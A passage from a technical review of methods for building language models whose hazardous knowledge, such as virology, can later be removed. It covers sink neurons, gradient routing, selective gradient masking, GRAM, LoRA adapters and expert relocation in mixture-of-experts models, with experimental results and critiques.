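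The improvement is therefore in protecting the retain data. For someone worried about weapons, it is more urgent to make the unlearning last, because the effects of these unlearning methods often disappear after a little fine-tuning. Confining such a method to one block does not obviously make its effects more permanent. *Learn to be Unlearned* is also an early result, presented as a poster at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

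This case assumes that mixing subjects in the same parameters makes unlearning more harmful, which has some support. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees, and concludes that unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when the subjects are more entangled. The models were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using topic labels and the supervised method of Shilov and colleagues. Medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed a separate group, as the neighbouring subjects that removing biology might damage.

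Deleting the whole block instead of using unlearning could harm the rest of the network, because every block helps process every text and the others can come to depend on it. In a related experiment, Ghosal and colleagues used gradient masking to send the updates from repeated stories to one set of neurons and all other updates to another. As training went on, deleting the first set increasingly harmed the model's predictions on new text. The researchers concluded that a removable part must be both inactive and unchanged while the network learns from other material.

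### A set of sink neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applies this lesson in a design called NULLs, which gives each source of training data its own removable part of the network. A source can be a single article, a publisher or a cluster of related documents. The paper's largest test treats each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles as a separate source.

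Six million separate modules would make the model too large, so each article gets its own combination of neurons instead. Each MLP layer has 500 backbone neurons that run for every article and 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article uses 100. The article's title seeds a random number generator that picks these 100, so the same title always gets the same neurons. The network multiplies the outputs of the other 7,900 sink neurons by zero, so they don't affect the prediction and are not updated by the article.

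Two articles share 1.25 sink neurons per layer on average (100 × 100 / 8,000), even when their subjects are closely related. Each sink neuron is active for about one article in 80, or roughly 75,000 of the six million, but each article's full combination of active sink neurons is almost certainly unique.

Facts settle in the sinks without being labeled, because sink neurons change less often than the backbone does. Suppose only one article gives the year a small bridge opened. The model went through Wikipedia seven times in about 100,000 training steps, so this article came up about once every 14,000 steps. Each time, both the backbone and the article's sinks learn a little about the year. Before the article comes up again, millions of others change the backbone and partly overwrite what it learned. Only one in 80 of those articles changes a given sink neuron, so the sinks keep more of what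 they learned.

After several exposures to the fact, the sinks alone predict the year well. The loss on that fact is then small, so it produces little gradient to train the backbone, and whatever the backbone had learned about the fact fades. When a fact appears in many articles, each article has different sinks but they all share the backbone, so the backbone is trained on the fact again before what it learned fades. Knowledge shared across articles therefore collects in the backbone.

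Ghosal and colleagues took this explanation from their work of the year before, when they used sinks to isolate passages that a model had memorised through repetition. Removing those sinks closed a little over half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated stories and its loss on unseen ones. In the newer work, they checked the explanation by making the sink pool smaller, so that articles shared more neurons. Slightly more article-specific knowledge then survived when they switched the sinks off, as one would expect if interference drives facts out of shared neurons.

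For the Wikipedia test, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 32 billion tokens. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, turned factual sentences from the articles into questions with one correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. The measure of knowledge is the truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answer)

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length, and a ratio above 1 counts as recalling the fact. To unlearn an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar remaining article and asked the questions again. They did this for 200 random facts found in several articles and 200 found in only one.

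Facts that appeared in several articles were almost unaffected. For most facts that appeared in only one article, the truth ratio fell close to zero. Some of these single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could predict them too, presumably because they follow from other facts it had learned. Overall, switching off the sinks gave much the same results as retraining. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed facts found only in the article. On four general tests, the new design averaged 56.0 per cent and a standard transformer 55.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

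The separation is clean even with six million sources, and it is the best evidence that a developer can prepare for removal without knowing what will need removing. But it shows that an article can be removed, whereas the knowledge behind a hazardous capability can be spread across many articles. Knowledge of how viruses spread between hosts, for example, appears in thousands of papers. If every paper is its own source, training puts this shared knowledge in the backbone, where it remains after any one paper is deleted. That result would satisfy a publisher with a copyright claim, since the model keeps only what it could have learned elsewhere, but it would not satisfy a developer worried about weapons.

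Deleting all the papers one after another would not work well either. In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues switched between sets of sinks and left the weights in place. They note that one can also remove a source for good by setting its sinks to zero. With the Wikipedia settings, the fraction of the pool that survives the removal of n random sources is

(1 − 100/8,000)ⁿ

Permanently deleting one article this way leaves 99 per cent of the model's article-specific knowledge intact, but deleting a hundred leaves only 28 per cent. A developer who deleted a thousand virology papers would destroy nearly all of it.

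A whole topic can be treated as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted a collection of web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and added the books as one more. With that cluster's sinks switched off, the model was about as good at predicting the books' text and answering questions about them as a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned them no faster. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with text about a city council meeting.

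In this test, however, the experimenters gave the books their own cluster, which amounts to naming the target before training. A developer who wants to avoid naming virology would have to hope that automatic clustering groups the hazardous papers together and leaves ordinary biology out. The sources chosen at training time determine what the developer can later remove. Ghosal and colleagues did not test a removal request that cuts across their clusters, and list this as an open problem.

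## The case for routing labelled data into a chosen module

A developer who already knows that virology is the hazard can use supervised routing, which means picking a module before training, labelling examples of virology, and arranging for those examples to change mainly that module. The developer then doesn't have to rely on clustering to group the virology papers together, or search the network for virology knowledge after training.

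Advocates of routing doubt that searching a trained network for a hazardous capability would work. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that researchers have had only modest success in finding the exact part of a trained network that performs a task. They suspect that this is why models quickly relearn a concept after someone prunes the neurons that seemed to hold it. They also think that a developer can make a network safer without understanding all of it, by using labelled data to control where the network learns a few dangerous capabilities.

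### One expert for each domain

DEMix is the simplest version of the idea. In *DEMIX Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced the MLP in every block of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. A document's source served as its label, so the documents needed no extra labelling. Every token of a medical paper went only through the medical expert.

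To test removal, they switched off one expert and let a weighted mixture of the other seven predict text from its domain. They compared the result with a model retrained with books in place of that domain's data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a higher figure means worse prediction.

| Text | All experts on | Its expert removed | Never in the training data |
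|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity 83 per cent as much as never training on that domain. For medical papers, the domain closest to virology, the figure was only 65 per cent. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets the domain, because all domains share the attention heads and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). These shared parameters probably explain much of the gap for medical papers.

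DEMix also has no shared MLP, so each expert has to learn ordinary English from its own domain. This works when every domain has hundreds of millions of words or more, but hazardous virology would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus. The same problem probably explains why DEMix did so badly on the children's stories used by Roland and colleagues, where each removable topic was rare.

### Masking the gradient

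Gradient routing lets the whole network process every example, but controls which parts of the network each example changes. In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the prediction, and a backward pass then works back from the loss to find the gradient for every weight. Cloud and colleagues multiply the signal on each connection in the backward pass by a number α, which can differ from one example to the next:

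routed ∂L/∂v = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · (routed ∂L/∂u) · ∂u/∂v

Here L is the loss, v is a unit in the network, i is the training example, and the sum runs over every unit u that receives v's output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. α doesn't change the prediction, because it applies only in the backward pass.

In theory a developer could choose a separate α for every connection and every example. In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers, mostly with ones and zeros, and usually give all the examples in a category the same mask. The code takes one line per layer:

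output = mask · a + (1 − mask) · stop(a)

The layer's activations are a, and the function stop returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants. If a neuron's activation is 3, its output is 3 whether the mask is 1 or 0. With a mask of 1, the gradient passes back through the neuron as usual. With a mask of 0, it does not, so this example does not change, through this neuron, the weights that produced the activation. For a virology paper, the developer would set the mask to 1 for neurons in the virology module and to 0 for the others in the same layer.

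### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The simplest demonstration uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Cloud and colleagues compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. They also added a penalty that pushes the 32 numbers towards zero, and a less important one that discourages correlation between the two halves.

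To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone, without letting its training affect the encoding. If it can redraw a 3, that half still carries information about 3s. Its average errors were as follows:

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
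| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Only routing and penalties together produced the intended split. With the penalties alone, both groups of digits were equally easy to reconstruct from the last 16 numbers. Routing alone left that half useless for reconstructing any of the ten digits, except in a variant with a separate main decoder for each group, where that half was useful for all ten.

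The last row suggests that routing may not fully remove virology from a network. An encoding trained only on 5 to 9 could represent 0 to 4 just as well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing stops labelled examples from changing a parameter, but other examples may change it in much the same way. A network that learns enough ordinary biology could represent some virology even if no virology paper changed it. Data filtering has the same limitation.

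Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it required heavy penalties. They managed to split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit. Routing also worked on a classifier for a hundred kinds of photograph, but accuracy fell significantly, and their brief checks suggested routing was the cause.

### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned gradient routing into a removal procedure with three steps.

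1. Expand: add new neurons, with random starting weights, to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget data, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on retain data to repair the damage.

The learning rate in the second step can be negative, in which case the original neurons get worse at predicting the chosen tokens while the new ones get better. Cloud and colleagues describe this as a possible tug of war between the two sets of neurons. They worried that this competition might explain the whole effect, but their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise.

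Cloud and colleagues tested the procedure on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were all the stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. In a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting those neurons made almost no difference. This is good evidence that routing put the knowledge in the extra neurons. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the retained stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed. The procedure beat data filtering only when some forget stories were unlabelled, which the researchers attribute to absorption.

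The same team also tried routing virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model at least as much as its virology. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps, and then on two of the hazardous texts. The final loss was 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

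A little of the separation survived, but the network had clearly not learned to work without the deleted neurons. Cloud and colleagues say their results depend heavily on which data they route, where they route it and how strong the masks are.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method of Shilov and colleagues, changes where the mask applies. The stop function described above acts on a neuron's activation, which leaves a gap. Take a neuron outside the virology module, and ignore its non-linear function. It receives an input x and computes h = w₁x, and the next layer receives y = w₂h. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradients for the two weights are

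∂L/∂w₁ = g · w₂ · x

∂L/∂w₂ = g · h

With x = 2, w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = 0.5 and g = 1, the activation h is 3, and the gradients are 1 for w₁ and 3 for w₂. Applying stop to h reduces the gradient for w₁ to zero but leaves the gradient for w₂ at 3. Training on a virology paper can therefore still change w₂, the neuron's outgoing weight, which stays in the network after the module is removed.

SGTM computes both gradients normally, then sets both to zero before updating the weights. This closes the gap and also does less harm to training. Blocking the gradient at h stops it from reaching anything behind h, so virology module neurons in earlier layers lose part of their gradient. With SGTM, they still receive it. Shilov and colleagues also mask every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some and let the forget data update all the others.

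Each category of training data gets its own treatment:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | The module only |
| Labelled retain data | Module set to zero | Everything except the module |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | All |

The network trains on retain data without the module, just as it will run after the module is deleted. The remaining parameters therefore have to work on their own, which addresses the damage seen in the 700-million-parameter model.

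Shilov and colleagues compared the two ways of masking on their Wikipedia model, with biology as the forget data. At the end of training, the model with activation masking was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data had been a fifth of the way through. They also trained a variant of SGTM that let biology articles change the outgoing weights. This variant predicted the retained subjects better than full SGTM did, but it had learned more biology at any given level of performance on those subjects, and its trade-off between the two was also worse than with filtering. This supports their explanation that knowledge leaks through the outgoing weights.

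Strict masking limits how much the full model learns about biology, which matters if the developer also wants to use that model, for instance in a vetted laboratory. Because only the small biology module could learn from labelled biology articles, the model before deletion predicted biology only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Shilov and colleagues then tried a module with four times as many neurons, and let biology articles change the embeddings and the outgoing weights of the MLPs. This raised the figure to 70 per cent. After deletion it fell to 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a filtered model. These changes therefore give the developer a more knowledgeable full model but somewhat weaker removal.

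### A core network with a module for each hazard

Roland and colleagues made this trade-off an adjustable setting in their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The core includes the embeddings, the attention heads, and a large MLP in every block that runs alongside the small modules. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router, because the label on each batch of training data determines which module runs.

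| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text, usually | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | Core and virology module | The module always, the core with probability p_as |

Like DEMix, GRAM has one expert per domain, but it adds a shared core so that a virology module, for example, doesn't have to learn English from a few virology papers. A third setting controls how often training samples data from each hazardous domain.

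The setting p_as determines how often virology papers may change the core. At 0 the separation is strictest, and at 1 the core learns from every virology batch. Roland and colleagues varied it on the children's stories described earlier. The scores are compute ratios, so 1 means as good as a model trained normally on everything:

| p_as | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
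| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the core learn from the special topics improved performance on everything, including the removed topics, where the developer wants performance to stay low. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5, so the core does learn from a substantial share of the hazardous text.

The other probability, p_cr, is meant to make the core work with modules on or off. When p_cr was 0, no module ever trained on general stories, and switching one on lowered the score on those stories from 0.98 to 0.87. When p_cr was 1, a module was always running and the core came to depend on it, so deleting all modules lowered the score to 0.79. At intermediate values, the score was about 0.93 both with a module on and with all modules deleted. Ghosal and colleagues had concluded that a removable part should stay inactive while the network learns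 from other material. These results suggest that it can sometimes be active, as long as the core also trains without it.

### Results with every example labelled

The first full test of GRAM used a model with 26 million parameters and four removable story topics. Roland and colleagues made the core MLP slightly narrower than the baseline model's MLP, so that the core plus one module had the same width as the baseline. The GRAM model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On general stories, the scores were 0.94 and 0.96. Both differences are within the margins of error over three runs, and the scores on removed topics were also nearly equal.

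The effect is visible in the stories. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, it wrote that the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields. A filtered model also produced a robot.

Roland and colleagues also raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, keeping their total share of the training data at a fifth. Scores stayed at about 0.9 on topics with their module on and about 0.88 on general stories. Scores on removed topics were between 0.65 and 0.74, and rose modestly as the number of topics grew.

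The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology and the three other domains described earlier. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, but only about 40 million tokens from each domain. The general data included other scientific papers in the same format. Without them, a model might have predicted virology papers badly just because it had never seen that format.

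GRAM's results on general text, the domain it kept and the domains it removed were close to those of filtering, averaged over five configurations with at most one module on. Virology reached about 0.98 with its module on. Increasing a multiplier on the module's output from 0 to 1 gradually raised virology from its deleted level to its full level without affecting general text, so a developer could also grant partial access.

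Roland and colleagues sampled the four domains at three or four times their share of the data, which complicates the comparison on kept domains. They did this because an inefficient way of combining small batches into one update had weakened the modules. With a corrected procedure and no extra sampling, a 200-million-parameter model scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on kept domains and 0.69 on removed ones. GRAM therefore seems not to need the extra sampling, although this was a single run.

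### Larger models and combined modules

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used more data for larger models and kept the four domains at 1 per cent of the general text. At each size they compared GRAM with a filtered model, keeping only virology, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout.

They tentatively suggest that larger models have lower ratios on removed domains because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself, and it falls further behind without virology data.

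This is encouraging for using routing on large models, but the evidence is thin because there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high because Roland and colleagues had corrected the batch procedure but kept the extra sampling. The largest commercial models are far bigger than this, and Roland and colleagues say Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

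If modules can be combined, one GRAM run could replace all sixteen filtered models. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, virology performance stayed the same as with the virology module alone. This surprised them because training had never run more than one module at a time, so the later layers had never received a sum of module outputs and could easily have failed on it. The researchers have no clear explanation for the result.

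### Adding the hazard back to a filtered model

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a strong rival to GRAM. The developer first trains a model on general data only, freezes its weights, and then trains a small adapter for each hazardous domain. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In the 800-million-parameter model, B had about 128 columns and A about 128 rows, which gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module. Training updated only A and B and used a mixture of hazardous and general text. Like GRAM, the whole procedure used as much compute as training one ordinary model.

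A clear advantage of LoRA, in principle, is that deleting the adapter restores a filtered model exactly, because the frozen model never trained on the hazardous data. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, by contrast, half of the virology batches also changed the core. LoRA still depends on labels, because the developer has to keep virology out of the frozen model's training data.

When every example is labelled, neither GRAM nor LoRA is clearly better. In the realistic test at 800 million parameters, they performed about equally on general text, kept domains and removed domains, and LoRA also followed filtering closely as models grew. On the children's stories, LoRA did worse than GRAM on general stories (0.84 against 0.94) but better at removal (0.69 against 0.77, where lower is better). In the single run at 200 million parameters with the corrected batch procedure, LoRA again removed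 more than GRAM but scored lower on general text and kept domains.

Roland and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's procedure and small MLPs with LoRA's. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the module's architecture. They caution that their test favoured LoRA, because each domain had little data and adapters may lack the capacity to learn from more. LoRA's performance also fell in every domain when all four adapters were on. If a developer needs only one hazardous capability at a time and can label the data well, these results give little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA.

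### The contrast with clusterability losses

Roland and colleagues contrast GRAM with methods that look for modules without supervision. They argue that learned routers in mixtures of experts do not reliably separate domains. They also cite the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues, which produced smaller circuits but, on their reading of that paper, did not make the clusters more specialised in particular tasks. GRAM assigns each domain to a module from the start and leaves the module free to represent the domain in any way, whereas a clusterability loss restricts the connections inside the network.

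This argument is reasonable given how the two methods are designed. Roland and colleagues show that labels can put a capability in a chosen module and that deleting the module has nearly the same effect as filtering the training data. But they did not train a model with a clusterability loss on the same data, so they did not measure how much worse a label-free method would do.

If a developer discovers a new hazard after training, GRAM has no module for it. The knowledge is somewhere in the core, and the developer must either search for it there or retrain the model.

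## The case for combining clusters with labelled examples

A developer can also combine routing with clustering, using labels to choose a module for virology and the network's own structure to help keep that module separate from the rest. The combination is most attractive for models that are already trained. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, so a developer can delete their experts one at a time, but the virology they have learned is probably spread over many experts. Labelled examples could show which experts virology texts rely on, and further training could concentrate the knowledge in those experts.

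### Seeds and constraints

More than twenty years ago, researchers studied how a few labels can help sort a large dataset into groups. They started from k-means, a simple clustering algorithm that places k centres at random, assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Labelled examples can set the starting point for clustering. In *Semi-supervised Clustering by Seeding*, Basu, Banerjee and Mooney (2002) placed each starting centre at the average of the labelled examples for one category. They then ran ordinary k-means without using the labels again, so even a labelled example could move to another cluster.

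Labels can also act as constraints. Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, used rules stating which pairs of points must or must not share a cluster. Their algorithm never breaks a rule, and it fails if it finds no permitted cluster for a point. They used it to identify road lanes from cars' GPS positions. Positions from one car on one trip had to share a lane unless the driver changed lanes, and positions at least four metres apart across the road could not share one. They scored each result by the percentage of pairs it correctly grouped or separated. Over 20 stretches of road, k-means alone averaged 58.0 per cent, the rules alone 50.4 per cent, and the two together 98.6 per cent.

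In this case, labels and structure together achieve what neither achieves alone. But lanes are separate from one another and the rules matched them closely, whereas virology has no similar gap separating it from other subjects. The rule about a single car also needs no lane labels, so it is closer to a grouping signal, like the document boundaries in EMO, than to a label for the target capability.

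Basu and colleagues clustered messages from internet discussion groups, using labelled examples either as seeds, which only set the starting clusters, or as constraints, which kept their labels fixed throughout. Constraints worked at least as well as seeds when all the labels were correct. Seeds worked better when some labels were wrong, because the algorithm could abandon the wrong labels. Labels helped a great deal with three groups about similar computing subjects, but very little with groups about atheism, baseball and space, which k-means could separate without them. Virology and ordinary biology are more like the computing groups. The clusters also got only slightly worse when some categories had no seeds, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to label only virology.

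In a neural network, seeding means training a module on a few labelled examples and then continuing with ordinary training. A constraint applies throughout training, as when a gradient mask confines the updates from every labelled virology paper to the module. If the labels wrongly include some harmless biology papers, deleting the module also removes what the model learned from them. Seeding lets later training correct such mistakes, but it also lets virology knowledge spread outside the module.

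### Giving each expert a role

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tested whether a seeded role survives later training. They took trained language models and made four copies of every transformer block, including its attention heads. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the copies. They named the copies after human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge.

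The seeds were 3,055 examples, mostly reasoning problems with step-by-step answers. One language model wrote the answers, and another labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it. Training then had three stages.

1. The labels send each token to its expert, and the experts learn to predict the next token.
2. The researchers freeze the experts and train only the router on the same examples, so that it learns to choose an expert without labels.
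3. They train the whole model on 939,000 other examples, with no role labels.

The last stage used about 300 times as many examples as the seed set and did not force the experts to keep their roles, but the router kept using them in much the same way throughout. This suggests that a little labelled data at the start can be enough to determine what each module does.

To test the experts' roles, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed one expert at a time from models built on the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert significantly lowered scores on every benchmark. Some tasks in a broad collection of difficult reasoning tasks depended on several experts at once.

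These ablations show that the experts had different roles, but they are weak evidence that a developer could remove knowledge this way. Every expert began as a full copy of the original block, so all four started with whatever virology knowledge the original model had. The seeds influence which copy handles a sentence but erase nothing from the other three. Removing the logic expert may hurt performance at mathematics partly because the other experts have had little training on the subject since they were copied. The roles are also far broader than virology, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that nobody has shown the method working on a base model above 3 billion parameters.

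They also tried copying only the MLPs and sharing the attention heads, as most mixtures of experts do. At some model sizes, the experts then specialised less clearly. This matters for anyone who wants to add a removable module to an existing mixture of experts.

### Choosing experts to copy

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses labels as both seeds and constraints. Its method, REX, starts with a trained mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can delete. Unlike GRAM, it could therefore deal with a hazard that the developer discovers only after training.

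REX was tested on three models with public weights, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. One was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token, along with a shared expert that always runs. The forget data for biology were a published collection of hazardous biology texts. The retain data were educational web pages.

REX first counts how often each expert is among those the router picks, separately for the forget and the retain data. It then subtracts one frequency from the other:

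Δᵢ = fᵢ(forget) − fᵢ(retain)

In each layer, it copies the experts with the largest Δ. Jin and colleagues copied eight per layer. Here is a hypothetical layer of five experts, in which each token uses two and the developer wants to copy two:

| Expert | f on forget data | f on retain data | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
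| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

REX copies experts 2 and 3. Expert 1 is the most used expert for hazardous biology, but also for everything else, so a copy of it would contain little that is specific to the hazard.

The copies serve as seeds because they can already process hazardous biology. The original experts 2 and 3 stay in the model, but REX scales them down, by half for biology in Qwen3.5. At full strength they would compete with their copies for the same tokens, and the move would take much more training. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

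### Moving the knowledge

REX then trains the expanded model on both forget data and retain data. For Qwen3.5 and biology, it used 164 million tokens of forget data and 109 million of retain data. During this stage, gradient masks allow forget data to change only the new experts and the router, and retain data to change only the original experts and the router. The attention heads, the embeddings and the shared expert stay frozen.

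On retain data, REX also excludes the new experts before the router selects eight experts, so the original experts must process that data without them. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade, because training keeps changing those experts without reinforcing that knowledge.

Two additional losses train the router to tell the two kinds of text apart. If z is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, the mass loss for Qwen3.5 and biology is

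6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on forget data

1 · max(0, z − 0.02) on retain data

If the new experts get 60 per cent of the weight on hazardous texts, the penalty is 6 × 0.15, or 0.9. It falls to zero once they get 75 per cent. The other loss, the rank loss, applies to retain data and pushes the router's highest score for any new expert a small margin below its eighth-highest score for an original one. The model needs this because nobody labels its inputs after training, so the router itself has to keep ordinary text away from the new experts.

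The router learned to give the new experts most of the routing weight on hazardous biology. Across the three models, their share rose from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent. Their share on ordinary text stayed much lower, although it reached 20 per cent in one model.

Jin and colleagues kept the new experts' weights fixed at this stage in the Qwen3.5 biology run and in three of the other five runs, so the forget data trained only the router. In these runs, what REX calls relocation meant copying some experts, weakening the originals, and training the router to prefer the copies.

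### Deleting the new experts

After relocation, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and clean up what remains with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an existing unlearning method. RMU pushes the model's internal state towards a fixed random direction on forget data and keeps it close to its original value on retain data. In Qwen3.5, the clean-up changes the MLPs in only three of the 40 layers.

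They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent, and general knowledge with MMLU. The scores for Qwen3.5 were as follows:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After relocation, with new experts | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| New experts put back after clean-up | 80.8 | 80.1 |

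Jin and colleagues' main result compares the last two rows. Removing the new experts lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. Compared with the original model, the cleaned-up model without the new experts scores 50.8 points lower on WMDP-Bio and 5.2 lower on MMLU.

Deletion alone achieved much less. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 18.9 points, to 62.9, which left 65 per cent of the original model's margin over guessing. Across all six combinations of model and subject, 56 to 90 per cent of that margin remained after deletion, before the clean-up.

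Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts must hold the hazardous knowledge because putting them back restores the score, but this is only partly convincing. The clean-up left the original experts in 37 of Qwen3.5's layers unchanged, and putting the new experts back routes hazardous texts around many of the experts it damaged. Some of the knowledge behind the restored score may therefore have been in the cleaned-up model already.

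A control experiment gives better evidence that the new experts matter. In the Intern-S2 model, deleting eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 78.9 per cent, averaged over five attempts, against 79.4 per cent with every expert present. Deleting the eight new experts lowered it to 64.3 per cent, while affecting MMLU almost the same as deleting random experts did. But random experts are an easy comparison, because the model may hardly use them on hazardous texts. A harder test would delete the eight original experts with the largest Δ from a model that had not gone through relocation.

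### What each part of REX contributes

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the relocation procedure, using Intern-S2 and biology. The figures are WMDP-Bio scores before any clean-up, and the original model scored 83.4:

| Procedure | With new experts | New experts deleted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relocation | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| New experts not hidden on retain data | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
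| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Gradient masks only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The full procedure leaves the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge after deletion, and the routing losses account for most of the improvement. Hiding the new experts helped when combined with those losses but made the result slightly worse without them.

Jin and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that both mechanisms help move knowledge out of the original experts. However, the drop from deletion is about the same in every row, and is largest with gradient masks alone. The full procedure ends lower mainly because its model has already lost about four points before deletion. The additions seem to work more by making the whole model forget some biology than by moving biology into the new experts. Each row is a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance. All four variants also used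 the same copied experts, so the comparison does not show how much the selection formula contributes.

A separate ablation compares deletion with the clean-up. WMDP-Bio scores for the three models were:

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation and deletion | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Clean-up of the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Relocation, deletion and clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

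In every model, the clean-up alone did more than relocation and deletion alone. For Qwen3.5, adding relocation and deletion to the clean-up lowered WMDP-Bio by a further 9.2 points and MMLU by 4.6. The MMLU drop was mostly in biology and health subjects.

The need for a clean-up suggests that moving knowledge in a finished model is much harder than deciding where the model learns it during training. Gradient masks keep new virology knowledge out of the original experts but do not erase what is already there. Knowledge in the attention heads and the shared expert cannot fade, because REX freezes those parts during relocation. So REX does not yet meet the requirement that deleting the module should bring the model close to one that never saw the forget data. Most of the fall in the score comes from a form of unlearning, which fine-tuning often reverses. However, Jin and colleagues found that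 removal lasted better with REX than with unlearning alone.

### Reserving one cluster

A more direct combination would train a network from scratch with both a clusterability loss and labels. The developer divides each layer into clusters, as Golechha and colleagues do, and reserves one of them for virology before training. Labelled virology papers may then change only the weights attached to neurons in the reserved cluster. For any weight w, one training step is

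change in w = −η · (m · ∂L/∂w − λ · ∂C/∂w)

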